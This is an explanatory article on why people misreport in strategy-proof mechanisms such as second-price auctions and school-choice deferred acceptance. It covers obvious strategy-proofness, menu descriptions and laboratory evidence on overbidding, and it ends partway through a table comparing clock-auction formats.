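# Why people misreport in strategy-proof mechanisms, and whether explanation helps

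## How truthful reporting works in auctions and school assignment

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome. For example, an auction turns bids into a winner and a price, and a school assignment system turns rankings of schools into school places. Economists have designed some mechanisms in which no participant can do better than report truthfully, but many people still misreport in them. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) cites a survey of applicants to the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs. The organisers advise applicants to rank jobs in their real order of preference, and a false ranking has almost no chance of getting them a better job, but 17 percent of those surveyed said they had submitted a false ranking.

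A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every other strategy, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, and manipulable if some participant can sometimes gain by misreporting. Dominance allows ties, and for many combinations of other people's reports, a false report leads to the same result as a true one. This matters a good deal when researchers count mistakes.

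### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Stamp dealers used the format as early as 1893, according to Li, and the economist William Vickrey reinvented it in 1961. A truthful report here is a bid equal to your value, meaning what the object is worth to you.

Suppose you value the item at 10. Only the highest of the other bids can affect you. If that bid is 12, bidding 10 loses the auction and costs you nothing, while bidding 13 wins but leaves you 2 worse off, because you pay 12 for something worth 10 to you. If the highest rival bid is 8, bidding 10 wins at a price of 8 and gains you 2. Bidding 7 forgoes that gain, and bidding above 10 doesn't increase it because you still pay 8.

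| Highest rival bid | Your gain if you bid 7 | Your gain if you bid 10 | Your gain if you bid 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write *v* for your value and *p* for the highest rival bid. You gain *v* − *p* if you win and nothing if you lose, so you want to win when *p* is below *v* and lose when it is above. A bid of *v* does this for every *p*. Bidding higher changes the result only when *p* falls between your value and your bid, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you. Bidding lower changes the result only when *p* falls between your bid and your value, and then you miss a profitable purchase. This assumes that you know your own value and that the bidders do not collude. In the more familiar first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, bidding your value could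 never earn you anything, so you have to bid less. People who carry that habit over to the second-price auction will bid too low.

Vickrey argued for truthful bidding in the second-price auction by comparing it to the ascending auction, in which the price rises, bidders drop out for good, and the last one left buys at the price where the final rival quit. It is easy to see that a bidder should stay in while the price is below their value and leave once it passes. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid, so the two auctions are the same in theory, but people play them very differently. Li attributes this difference to obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter property that only the ascending auction has.

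### Deferred acceptance

School places have no prices. Students rank schools, and the school authority sets each school's priorities, the order in which it admits applicants. Priorities are commonly based on having an older sibling at the school, living nearby and lottery numbers. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, first treated school assignment as a problem of mechanism design and found serious shortcomings in the plans that Boston and other American cities were using.

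Most cities chose a much older remedy, deferred acceptance (DA). Gale and Shapley (2013) proposed it in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962. They began with an applicant's worry that telling a college it is his third choice may hurt his chances there. DA removes this worry. Every student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and each school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, again keeping those with the highest priority and rejecting the rest. When no school rejects anyone, the provisional places become final.

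Take three students and three schools with one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's preferences | X | Y | Z |
| Ben's preferences | X | Y | Z |
| Cal's preferences | Y | X | Z |
| Priority at X | Ben | Ann | Cal |
| Priority at Y | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| Priority at Z | Ann | Ben | Cal |

If all three report truthfully, Ann and Ben apply to X and Cal applies to Y. X tentatively accepts Ben, who has higher priority there, and rejects Ann. Y tentatively accepts Cal. Ann then applies to Y, where she outranks Cal, so Y accepts her and rejects Cal. Cal applies to X, is rejected because Ben has higher priority, and then applies to Z. Ben ends up at X, Ann at Y and Cal at Z.

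Ann lost nothing by applying to X first. Seats stay provisional until the end, so she had the same claim to Y in the second round as she would have had in the first. If Ben and Cal keep to their reports, no other list would have served her better. Of her six possible rankings, the three that place Y above Z get her Y and the other three get her Z, so she cannot get X. A general proof also has to rule out gains from the chains of rejections that a false list can set off. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, credit the proof to work by Dubins, Freedman and Roth in the early 1980s.

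DA's guarantee covers only the side that applies, which here is the students. A matching is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. In *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, Roth (2007) presents his theorem that no mechanism that always produces stable matchings can make truth a dominant strategy for everyone on both sides. Covering the students is enough for public schools, because the schools' priorities come from fixed rules and only the students have anything to misreport.

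Limits on list length cause more problems in practice. Paris lets students rank up to eight high schools in districts that typically have ten to seventeen, and *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) lists many other systems with such caps. DA is no longer strategy-proof under a cap. If Ann, Ben and Cal could each name only one school, Ann would go unplaced if she named X but could get Y by naming it instead.

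### The Boston mechanism

Until the reform of 2005, Boston assigned pupils by a different rule, known as the Boston mechanism or immediate acceptance. It also starts with first choices and uses priorities, but it assigns seats permanently at each step. It considers second choices only after it has settled all the first choices, and only for the seats that remain.

Under this mechanism, the first step permanently assigns the same three students' first two places, with Ben going to X and Cal to Y. Ann's second choice, Y, is now full, so she ends up at Z. She would have done better to skip her top choice and rank Y first. She has the highest priority at Y, so she would have got it, and Cal would have gone to Z. When Ann reports truthfully, she also has what economists call justified envy, meaning that she prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority there to her own.

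Families in Boston understood at least part of this. The school district's guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to consider less popular schools, and a parents' group in the city's West Zone advised its members either to put an undersubscribed school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues document. This was sensible advice under the Boston mechanism. Under DA, a parent who follows it risks losing a place at a school they prefer and gains nothing in return, yet the forms for the two mechanisms look alike to parents.

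### Top trading cycles and serial dictatorship

In top trading cycles (TTC), each student points to her favourite school among those with seats left, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. When the pointing forms a loop, each student in it gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves, and the process repeats with the remaining students. This lets students trade priorities, and the mechanism is strategy-proof.

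With the preferences above, TTC and DA give the same result. If Ben instead liked Y best and X second, DA would still send Ben to X and Ann to Y, though each would prefer the other's place. TTC would let them swap, and Cal, who outranks Ben at Y, would then have justified envy. When Boston had to choose between the two, Superintendent Thomas Payzant recommended DA, partly because he thought a family should perhaps not be able to trade away a priority it holds because of a sibling, and partly because TTC is harder to explain to parents.

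Serial dictatorship puts students in a single order, often by lottery. The first gets her favourite school, the second gets his favourite of the remaining schools, and so on. Since a student's list affects neither her place in the order nor what earlier students take, a truthful list always gets her the school she likes best among those left when her turn comes. Li calls the lottery version random priority and distinguishes a static form, in which everyone submits a list beforehand, from a dynamic form, in which people choose one after another.

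### What counts as a mistake

A report is dominated if some other report does at least as well against everything the others might submit and strictly better against something. Submitting a dominated report is a mistake whether or not it changes the outcome. Suppose Ann, under DA, ranks Y first and X second. Against Ben's and Cal's actual lists she still gets Y and has lost nothing. Had Ben put Z first, however, her true list would have won her X, and the false one would have left her at Y. She was lucky. (A few misreports carry no risk at all. Ben has the top priority at X, so once he ranks X first he can scramble the rest of his list as he likes.)

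Researchers therefore count misreports, which are any untruthful reports, separately from consequential misreports, which change what the participant receives. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) identify consequential misreports by holding everyone else's submitted list fixed and checking whether the false list changed the participant's payoff. Under DA, 74 percent of the parents in their experiment misreported, but only 13 percent of all parents changed their own payoff by doing so, and all of those parents did worse. The paper also defines an obvious mistake as failing to rank your favourite school first when your priority guarantees you a seat there. Ben would make this mistake by ranking any school above X.

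It is less clear whether a student makes a mistake when she leaves out a school because she is sure it will reject her. If she is right, she loses nothing, and Che and colleagues say a rational applicant may well do this, for instance to save effort or avoid disappointment. If she is wrong, she has given up a place she wanted. An observer who sees only her list cannot tell whether she was right, or even that she wanted the school.

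Much of the evidence comes from laboratories because in a real auction or school system only the participants know their true preferences, so a low bid may be an error or may reflect a low value. In the laboratory, experimenters can set the value of each outcome by paying participants for it, a method called induced values. In a 1987 auction experiment that Li describes, Kagel, Harstad and Levin told each bidder the dollar value of a virtual prize and paid the winner that value minus the price. Freer and colleagues did the same with schools, paying £55 for a place at a participant's top school, down to £2 for the seventh. Ranking the schools in any order other than by payment is then a misreport. The method assumes that participants care only about the money. Someone who also dislikes being turned down by their first choice may have a reason to submit a list that the experimenter counts as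 a misreport.

### Why designers want truthful reports

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, the economists who advised on the Boston reform, had to use the city's own records to persuade officials. They looked at kindergarten applicants in 2001–02 who had listed more than one school and received none of them. Of these 159 children, 64 percent would have got a school on their list if their parents had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top. An honest or badly judged list could therefore leave a child without a listed school that a different list would have secured. The calculation changes one family's list at a time, so it does not show that all 64 percent could have gained together, since some of those children would have displaced others.

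Other families knew how to strategise, and Payzant told the school committee that a strategy-proof mechanism "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who do not strategise or do it badly. The economists report that this fairness argument was among the most persuasive. Officials also wanted reliable data on where families wanted to go, because they were debating whether to redraw the zones that give children priority at nearby schools. In a memorandum, staff complained that many of the submitted choices were strategic. A strategy-proof rule also simplifies the advice to families, who need only visit schools and list them in the order they like them.

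All of these benefits depend on people reporting truthfully. Suppose Ann, under DA, decides that Y is out of reach and submits X, Z, Y. She gets Z, and Y goes to Cal, who has lower priority there. Her submitted list shows no justified envy because it ranks Z above Y, but she truly prefers Y, so she has lost a place she wanted more and has justified envy. The authority's records also understate the demand for Y. In the DA markets Freer and colleagues studied, no participants had justified envy according to the submitted rankings, but 14 percent did according to their true preferences.

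Li concludes that participants must be able to see for themselves that reporting truthfully is safe, and gives several reasons why they might not see this. The rules may be new to them, or may resemble old rules that called for strategy. Many people take part only once and cannot learn from experience. Some do not believe the organisers, and organisers have sometimes been wrong. In Boston, the advisers thought the old word-of-mouth advice might survive for several years after the switch to DA, so they simulated assignments with families submitting the same lists as before. For kindergarten, 73.7 percent of children got their stated first choice under DA, compared with 77.9 percent under the old mechanism. Roughly equal shares got one of their top three.

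## Theories of why a safe strategy is hard to recognise

To prove that you should bid your value in a second-price auction, you consider each possible set of rival bids in turn and compare what each of your own possible bids would earn. Economists call this contingent reasoning. Laboratory subjects find it difficult, and Li cites work by Esponda and Vespa showing that people reason better about events they have observed than about hypothetical ones.

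Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that many behavioural theories of games do not account for the difficulty of recognising a safe strategy. They assume that players understand the rules but misjudge what the others will do. A dominant strategy is a best reply to any belief about the others, so these theories predict almost no misreporting in a strategy-proof mechanism. Li instead looked for the cause in how people understand the rules.

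### Obvious strategy-proofness

An example adapted from Li's paper shows what a person loses without contingent reasoning. You choose Up or Down while another player chooses Left or Right, and the table gives your payoff.

| | Other player chooses Left | Other player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Up | 4 | 2 |
| You choose Down | 3 | 1 |

Up is dominant because it pays one more than Down in each column. But suppose you can only keep in mind that Up pays 4 or 2 and Down pays 3 or 1. That would still be true if Down's two payoffs were swapped, and Up would then no longer be dominant, because Down would pay more when the other player chose Right. You need to be able to distinguish these two games to see that Up is safe.

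Li defines a stricter kind of dominance that a person can recognise even with this handicap. Let *s* stand for everything the other participants and chance might do, and *u* for your payoff. Truthful play is dominant if, for every alternative strategy and every *s*,

*u*(truth, *s*) ≥ *u*(alternative, *s*).

It is obviously dominant if, for every alternative strategy and at every point where that strategy could first depart from truthful play,

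min over *s* of *u*(truth, *s*) ≥ max over *s* of *u*(alternative, *s*),

where *s* now covers only what is still possible once play has reached that point. The first condition compares the two strategies under the same *s*. The second compares truth at its unluckiest with the alternative at its luckiest, so nobody has to match up the cases. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if truthful play is obviously dominant for every participant.

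For a bidder who values an object at 10 in a sealed-bid second-price auction, the worst result of bidding 10 is to lose and gain nothing. The best result of bidding 13 is to win when all rivals bid 0, for a gain of 10. Bidding 10 would also have won that auction at the same price, but the bidder sees this only by holding the rival bids fixed.

In an ascending auction where the price has reached 6, the same bidder gets 0 for certain by leaving. Staying with a plan to leave at 10 gives at least 0, and a gain is possible. When the price reaches 10, leaving gives 0 and staying can't give more.

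| Decision | Worst result of truthful play | Best result of departing from it | Obviously safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 10 or 13 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Clock at 6: stay or leave | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Clock at 10: leave or stay | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game you could mistake for yours if you knew only which moves you might have to make and which outcomes could follow. Bidding your value in a second-price auction fails this test because a third-price auction fits the same description. In both, you either win and pay no more than your bid, or lose and pay nothing. But in a third-price auction, bidding above your value can be more profitable than bidding your value.

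An obviously strategy-proof mechanism can therefore be safe even for people who cannot understand how it works. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission completed a spectrum auction that included a reverse auction, in which it paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. Software set the offers while solving an interference problem with up to 3,000 stations, and Li notes that most bidders lacked the computing power to check the solution. They didn't need to check it, because each station faced a falling offer and only had to stay in until the offer fell below what its rights were worth to it.

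The definition can also be understood in terms of trust. Suppose an organiser can make each participant only those promises that the participant could catch it breaking. Li proves that such an organiser can carry out exactly the rules that have an obviously strategy-proof version. In a sealed-bid auction, a dishonest auctioneer who opens your bid of 10 can invent a rival bid of 9.99, and you would then have done better to bid less. In a clock auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how high you are willing to go, and staying in until the price reaches 10 remains your best plan even if some of the rivals are imaginary. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports a related theorem by Akbarpour and Li about auctions that maximise the seller's revenue. Among the strategy-proof ones, only the ascending auction leaves the seller nothing to gain from breaking the rules in ways that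 bidders can't detect.

### Which mechanisms have an obvious version

Obvious strategy-proofness depends on the procedure, so if two procedures produce the same outcomes, only one may meet the standard. Serial dictatorship meets it when students choose in turn. If they all submit lists before a lottery sets the order, the mechanism is still strategy-proof but not obviously so, because an honest list might get a student her third choice, while a list headed by her second choice might get her the second. Li shows that TTC has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more participants, although Troyan later identified special priorities under which one exists.

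Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof*, proved that with at least three students and three schools, there are priorities for which no procedure that always produces a stable matching, including DA, is obviously strategy-proof. The result holds whether students submit a ranked list, as is usual, or answer any other sequence of questions.

The proof uses priorities that rotate. Let X rank the students Ann, Ben, Cal, let Y rank them Ben, Cal, Ann, and let Z rank them Cal, Ann, Ben. Two possible preference lists for each student are enough. Whatever the organiser asks, some student must be the first to reveal which of her two lists is hers, and by symmetry we can assume it is Ann. Suppose her true order is Y, X, Z. If she answers truthfully, Cal may also want Y, where he outranks her, and she may end up at X. If she answers as though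 her order were Z, Y, X, Ben and Cal may both want X. X then rejects Cal, Cal takes Z from Ann, and Ann gets Y, her true first choice. So the worst outcome she can get by telling the truth is worse for her than the best outcome she can get by lying.

There is an exception when schools' priorities are similar enough to contain no cycles. A cycle occurs when one school ranks student *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, while another ranks *c* above *a*. For priorities without cycles, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski construct an obviously strategy-proof series of questions that gives the same outcome as deferred acceptance (DA). At each step, either one student can choose any remaining school, or two students each have first claim on some of the remaining schools. In the simplest case, every school uses the same exam ranking, and DA amounts to serial dictatorship.

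A cycle does not always rule out an obvious version. In the original example, X ranked Ben, Ann, Cal and Y ranked Cal above Ben. These priorities form a cycle, but they match one of the cases for which the paper finds suitable questions. Ann is first asked whether Z is her favourite, and then whether Y is. She has top priority at both, so if she says yes to either, she gets that school at once. If she says no twice, she will get either X or her choice of Y and Z. Ben is then asked whether X is his favourite. He says yes and gets it, Ann picks Y, and Cal gets Z. This is the same result as under DA, and nobody has had to think through what the others might want.

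Real systems are unlikely to be so convenient, because priorities for siblings or neighbours favour different children at different schools. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that in large markets with random priorities, it is very likely that no stable procedure is obviously strategy-proof for more than two applicants. They infer that there may be no way to describe DA that makes its safety more apparent, and that better explanations may not prevent applicants' mistakes. On this view, organisers have to earn applicants' trust instead.

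### How far ahead a player must look

Obvious strategy-proofness removes the need to think case by case about other people's moves, but a player may still have to plan a long series of her own. The standard example is chess. If White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better, but it can still be hard to find.

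Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, vary how many of her own future moves a player can plan. Her plan passes their test if its worst possible result, whatever happens at the points she has not planned for, is at least as good as the best possible result of doing something else now. She may revise the plan each time she moves.

| Own future moves a player can plan | Standard | Example that meets it |
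|---|---|---|
| All | Obviously strategy-proof | A winning strategy in chess, if there is one |
| One | One-step simple | Ascending auction |
| None | Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Posted price; choosing schools in turn |

When the clock is at 3, the bidder with a value of 10 can reason that if she stays in now and leaves at the next price, she loses nothing and might win cheaply. She can repeat this reasoning at each price until the clock reaches 10, so she never has to think more than one step ahead. A bidder who could not plan even that step would have no safe move, because she might stay at 3 and end up paying 15, or leave at 3 and miss a gain of 7. She could still safely buy at a posted price of 8, since that requires no planning.

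Some mechanisms without money meet the weakest of these standards and still look confusing. Pycia and Troyan describe a game in which two players divide 100 objects by taking turns to claim one or pass. One player likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and she is offered object 1 on her first move. Passing is obviously dominant, but she may have to wait through dozens of moves before she can claim object 100 or go back to object 1. The stricter standard of one-step simplicity excludes games like this.

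Stricter standards can limit what the designer achieves. For the sale of a single object, Pycia and Troyan show that the designer loses nothing by requiring one-step simplicity instead of obvious strategy-proofness. Ruling out all foresight, however, leaves little besides posted prices, and a seller who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers cannot always find the buyer with the highest value. Where no money changes hands, letting people choose in turn meets the strictest standard and is still efficient, meaning that no other assignment makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. But it gives up the separate priorities at each school, which school authorities adopt DA to respect.

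### The menu behind every strategy-proof mechanism

All of this work changes what participants do. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) keeps the procedure, in which each participant submits one list once, and changes how the organiser explains it. The paper starts from a theorem that Hammond published in 1979.

A participant's menu is the set of outcomes she could get by varying her own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Her report cannot change the menu, because the menu already covers every report she might make. Hammond's theorem is that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each participant always gets the outcome on her menu that her report ranks highest.

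A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives you the item on your menu that you ranked highest. Suppose first that the mechanism is strategy-proof. Some report would get you each item on your menu, and the truthful report does at least as well as any other, so it gets you your favourite. Conversely, suppose the mechanism always gives you the item on your menu that you ranked highest. Reporting truthfully then gets you your true favourite on the menu, and no other report can get you anything that is not on it.

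In a second-price auction where the highest rival bid is 8, your menu has two items, the object at a price of 8 or nothing at no cost. You get the object if you bid above 8 and nothing if you bid below 8. If the object is worth 10 to you, bidding 10 gets you the item you prefer. In a first-price auction, the menu would include the object at 8.01, at 9 and at 10, and bidding truthfully would get you the most expensive of these.

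The Boston mechanism fails the same test. Ann's menu is Y and Z, but her truthful list gets her Z, which she likes less. Under DA, she has the same menu and gets Y.

A menu description shows participants why a mechanism is strategy-proof. The organiser first explains how the other participants' reports determine your menu, and then that you will get the item on it that you ranked highest. Your own report can't change the menu, and ranking truthfully gets you your favourite item from it. Serial dictatorship is usually described this way, which may be why even newcomers tend to see that truthful reporting is safe under it.

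Katuščák and Kittsteiner, in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, also propose describing strategy-proof mechanisms this way. As Gonczarowski and colleagues describe it, this version finds your menu by running the whole mechanism repeatedly with different reports from you. For DA, this could mean running it three times, with Ann listing only X, then only Y, then only Z, to see which schools admit her. The method works for any strategy-proof mechanism, but it is cumbersome when there are many schools.

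### A menu for deferred acceptance

Gonczarowski and colleagues found a way to get a student's DA menu from a single run. To find Ann's menu, they leave her out and run DA with the schools making the offers and each student holding the best offer received so far. Her menu is then every school that has a free seat or ranks her above the student it ends up with.

In the example, when the procedure is run without Ann, X offers its seat to Ben, Y offers its seat to Cal, and Z offers its seat first to Ben and then to Cal, who both turn it down. X is not on Ann's menu because it prefers Ben to her. Y and Z are on her menu because Y prefers her to Cal and Z has a free seat. She ranks Y above Z, so she gets Y. Similar runs without Ben and without Cal give Ben a menu of X and Z and Cal a menu of only Z. The resulting assignments match those of DA.

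The paper's proof that this always works has four steps. First, because DA is strategy-proof, Y is on Ann's menu exactly when she would get it by listing Y alone. Second, every stable matching leaves the same students without a place, so if Ann lists only Y, her result is the same whether the students or the schools make the offers. Third, when the schools make the offers, she gets Y exactly when Y makes her an offer. Finally, Y makes offers in order of priority, so it reaches Ann exactly when it ranks her above the student it would otherwise end up with, or when it would otherwise have an empty seat.

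It matters that the schools make the offers. Suppose there are only two schools, P and Q, with one seat each. Eli likes P best and Fay likes Q best. P ranks Fay first, Dana second and Eli third, while Q ranks Eli first, Dana second and Fay third. If students make the offers and Dana stays out, Eli gets P and Fay gets Q. Both schools prefer Dana to the student they have, which wrongly suggests that she could get either. If she applies to P, P rejects Eli, Eli goes to Q and displaces Fay, and Fay goes to P and displaces Dana. She is also displaced if she applies to Q, so her menu is empty. When the schools make the offers, P gets Fay and Q gets Eli, and neither school would give up its student for Dana.

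This description is consistent with Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's theorem, even though it seems to do what they had doubted was possible. The theorem concerns a procedure that must be obviously safe for all the students at once, whereas a menu description addresses one student at a time and treats everyone else's list as already submitted. For that student, choosing from a menu meets even the strictest of Pycia and Troyan's standards. But she still has to submit her list before she sees the menu, so she has to understand that her list will be used to choose for her.

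The description also makes it hard to see that the results fit together and never put two students in one seat, because it calculates each student's result separately. In the run without Ann, for example, Cal holds a seat at Y that he does not get in the end. The usual description of DA makes it clear that the results fit together, but it makes it hard to see that reporting truthfully is safe.

For TTC, a small change to the usual description is enough to show Ann's menu. The mechanism first carries out trades that do not involve Ann until none is left. The schools that remain are her menu, because every chain of pointing now leads back to her, so any school she points to will complete a loop. She then chooses, and the mechanism finishes the remaining trades. The order of trades does not affect TTC's result, so this is the ordinary mechanism with Ann's turn postponed. According to Gonczarowski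 and colleagues, Morrill and Roth have since adopted this argument in a survey of TTC, and wrote that it might have helped them explain the mechanism to school districts.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no comparable change works for DA. The usual description of DA goes through each student's list from the top down, keeps a record of only one tentative matching, and ends with everybody's assignment. With *n* students and *n* schools, this record grows roughly in proportion to *n*. A description that also works out Ann's menu before using her list, while still going through the lists from the top down and ending with everybody's assignment, needs a record that grows at least in proportion to *n*². That is nearly as much as copying out every student's complete list.

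The result depends on all of these requirements. If the schools may make the offers, or if the description only has to give Ann's own assignment, a short record is enough. An organiser can therefore use a compact menu description of DA, but it will not look much like the procedure that official videos and leaflets usually show. Families would have to trust that the two give the same result.

### What the theories predict

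If failures of contingent reasoning cause misreporting, people should report truthfully more often in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones, and when students choose in turn rather than submit lists, even though the outcomes should in theory be the same. Posted prices should be easier still. For DA with ordinary school priorities, asking students about their choices step by step cannot make truthful play obviously safe, though it might help in some other way. Menu descriptions should help people who can follow a proof of safety but cannot find one in the usual description. That benefit could disappear if working out the menu is too confusing, which the theorems do not measure.

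These standards also don't predict how many people will misreport, or in which direction. A bidder who can't see that 10 is the right bid might bid 13, or 7, or 10 anyway because it seems natural. The standards are also pass or fail. The second-price auction, DA and TTC all fail obvious strategy-proofness, so that standard gives no reason to expect more mistakes in one than in another. Li wants theories that rank mechanisms by their degree of simplicity, and warns that economists are poor judges of what is simple because they can no longer see these mechanisms as a newcomer does.

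Finally, the definitions, like the method of induced values, assume that people care only about what they end up with. But choosing in turn would also help a student who understands the rules and hates to be turned down, because she would see which schools were still available before she named one. So even if a redesign raises truthful reporting, that alone does not show that confusion caused the misreporting.

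## Laboratory evidence from auctions

The sealed-bid second-price auction and the ascending auction make a good test of these theories because they should produce the same results. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, showed that people behave differently in them. They assigned bidders their values and had them play one format 30 times, with new values each time. Bidders in the ascending auctions soon learned to leave at their values, and 76 percent of those auctions ended at the second-highest value, the price that truthful bidding would produce. Li puts the figure for the sealed-bid auctions at no more than 20 percent. Prices in the sealed-bid auctions stayed too high even after 30 rounds of practice.

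The experiment had only two groups of bidders in each format. When the economist Ronald Harstad reexamined the data in 2000, he found that most people had started the sealed-bid auctions by bidding below their values, then quickly raised their bids above those values. Many of these bidders therefore picked up the habit of overbidding during the experiment.

### How far people overbid

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, changed the pricing rule to see whether bidders would respond. Business and economics students in Houston bid in markets of five or ten. Each student's value for the object was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $28.30, and each started with $10 to cover losses. After every auction, they all saw all the bids and the corresponding values. Some groups played first-price auctions, some second-price, and some third-price, where the winner pays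 the third-highest bid and it makes sense to bid above your value.

| Auction | Bidders | Bids below value | Bids within 5 cents of value | Bids above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 5 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| First-price | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Second-price | 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Second-price | 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |
| Third-price | 5 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |
| Third-price | 10 | 5.0% | 10.4% | 84.6% |

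These students clearly responded to the pricing rule. They bid below their values when they would have to pay their own bids, and bid most aggressively when the price depended on the third-highest bid. But in the second-price auction, where the right answer is simplest to state, most of them bid too high. They typically added about a dollar to their value, whether it was high or low. That was a sizeable mistake, since the winner could have expected a profit of $4.72 if all five bidders had been truthful.

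### Why practice teaches so little

Overbids seldom cost anything, because the highest rival bid seldom falls between a bidder's value and her bid. Suppose your value in the Houston auctions is $10, you bid $11, and your four rivals bid truthfully. The chance that their highest bid falls between $10 and $11 is about 0.7 percent, and when it does, you lose about 50 cents on average. Overbidding by $1 therefore costs you less than half a cent per auction on average. If your value is $25 and you bid $26, the chance rises to about 10 percent, but the average cost is only about five cents.

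In the actual auctions with five bidders, winners lost money a quarter of the time. Since each person won only about one auction in five, a typical bidder lost money in 5 percent of auctions. With ten bidders, the figure was 2.6 percent. A student who bid too high and still made money had no reason to suspect that a lower bid would have won at the same price. According to EconPort, an online economics handbook, overbidding can continue as long as bidders' average profits stay positive.

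Kagel and Levin found that only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their values in at least the last five auctions. They also looked for signs that students switched to truthful bidding after a loss and found none. Some later experiments did find less overbidding among people who had already lost money by overbidding, so bidders may learn something from losses when they happen.

*Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examines the 1993 data and finds that overbidding stayed equally common while the auctions became more efficient. It attributes the improvement to the size of overbids varying less from bidder to bidder over time. If everyone overbids by a dollar, the object still goes to the person who values it most, but that person pays a dollar too much. An organiser who checked only who won could easily miss the overbidding.

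In *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016) describe bidders who know that a higher bid can bring gains and losses but overestimate the extra chance of winning or underestimate the possible loss. When the economists varied the losses from overbidding, bidding in second-price auctions changed considerably. Bidders who understood that truthful bidding is never worse would have ignored the size of those losses. McGee and Levin later found that similar changes had much less effect in ascending auctions.

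### Sealed bids against a rising clock

Li tested obvious strategy-proofness in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, and published the experiment with the theory in 2017. He divided the students into 36 fixed groups of four. Half the groups played sealed-bid second-price auctions, and the other half played ascending-clock auctions. Each student's value was the sum of a group amount between $10 and $110 and a personal amount between $0 and $20, but students saw only the total. The instructions gave no advice about how to bid.

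After ten rounds, both halves switched to a version that was probably unfamiliar to everyone. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest by more than X, a random amount between $0 and $3, and then paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the clock version, once only one bidder remained, the price rose by a further X. Truthful bidding is still dominant in both versions, but it is obviously dominant only in the clock version. If the clock's advantage came only from familiarity, it should have shrunk in these rounds.

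| Average gap between second-highest bid and second-highest value | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with X, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with X, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

With truthful bidding, the winner of a standard auction would make about $4 on average, so the average error in the sealed-bid format was larger than the winner's expected profit. Standard clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely than sealed-bid ones to end within $2 of the predicted price. Bidders in the standard sealed-bid auctions improved with practice, but those in the clock auctions were still doing much better after five rounds.

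The students then played a serial dictatorship for four cash prizes. In some groups they submitted ranked lists, and in others they chose in turn from the prizes that were left. Everyone could see what each prize was worth, so ranking them took no judgement, yet 29 percent of the lists were wrong. When students submitted lists, 36 percent of games did not end in the outcome that truthful play would produce, compared with 7 percent of games when they chose in turn.

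To see whether higher stakes would help, Li repeated the comparison with 404 people who played only once, for prizes twelve times as large. The failure rates were 40 percent with lists and 8 percent with turns. The most common error in both experiments was to put the second-best prize first and the best prize second. People who submitted a wrong list in the one-shot game earned $2.30 less on average than they would have with a correct one.

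### Which part of the clock helps

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders act as the price rises, watch it rise, and see rivals leave. Only the first of these differences makes truthful bidding obviously safe. To separate the effects of these differences, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) added three formats to Li's original two. They used his instructions, screens and random values with students in Berlin, and had 64 to 72 participants in each format.

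| Format | When bidders decide | What they see | Obviously strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | Beforehand | Results only | No |
| Sealed bid with replay | Beforehand | A clock acts out the bids, exits hidden | No |
| Sealed bid with full replay | Beforehand | A clock acts out the bids, exits shown | No |
| Blind clock | As the price rises | The clock, exits hidden | Yes |
| Ordinary clock | As the price rises | The clock, exits shown | Yes |

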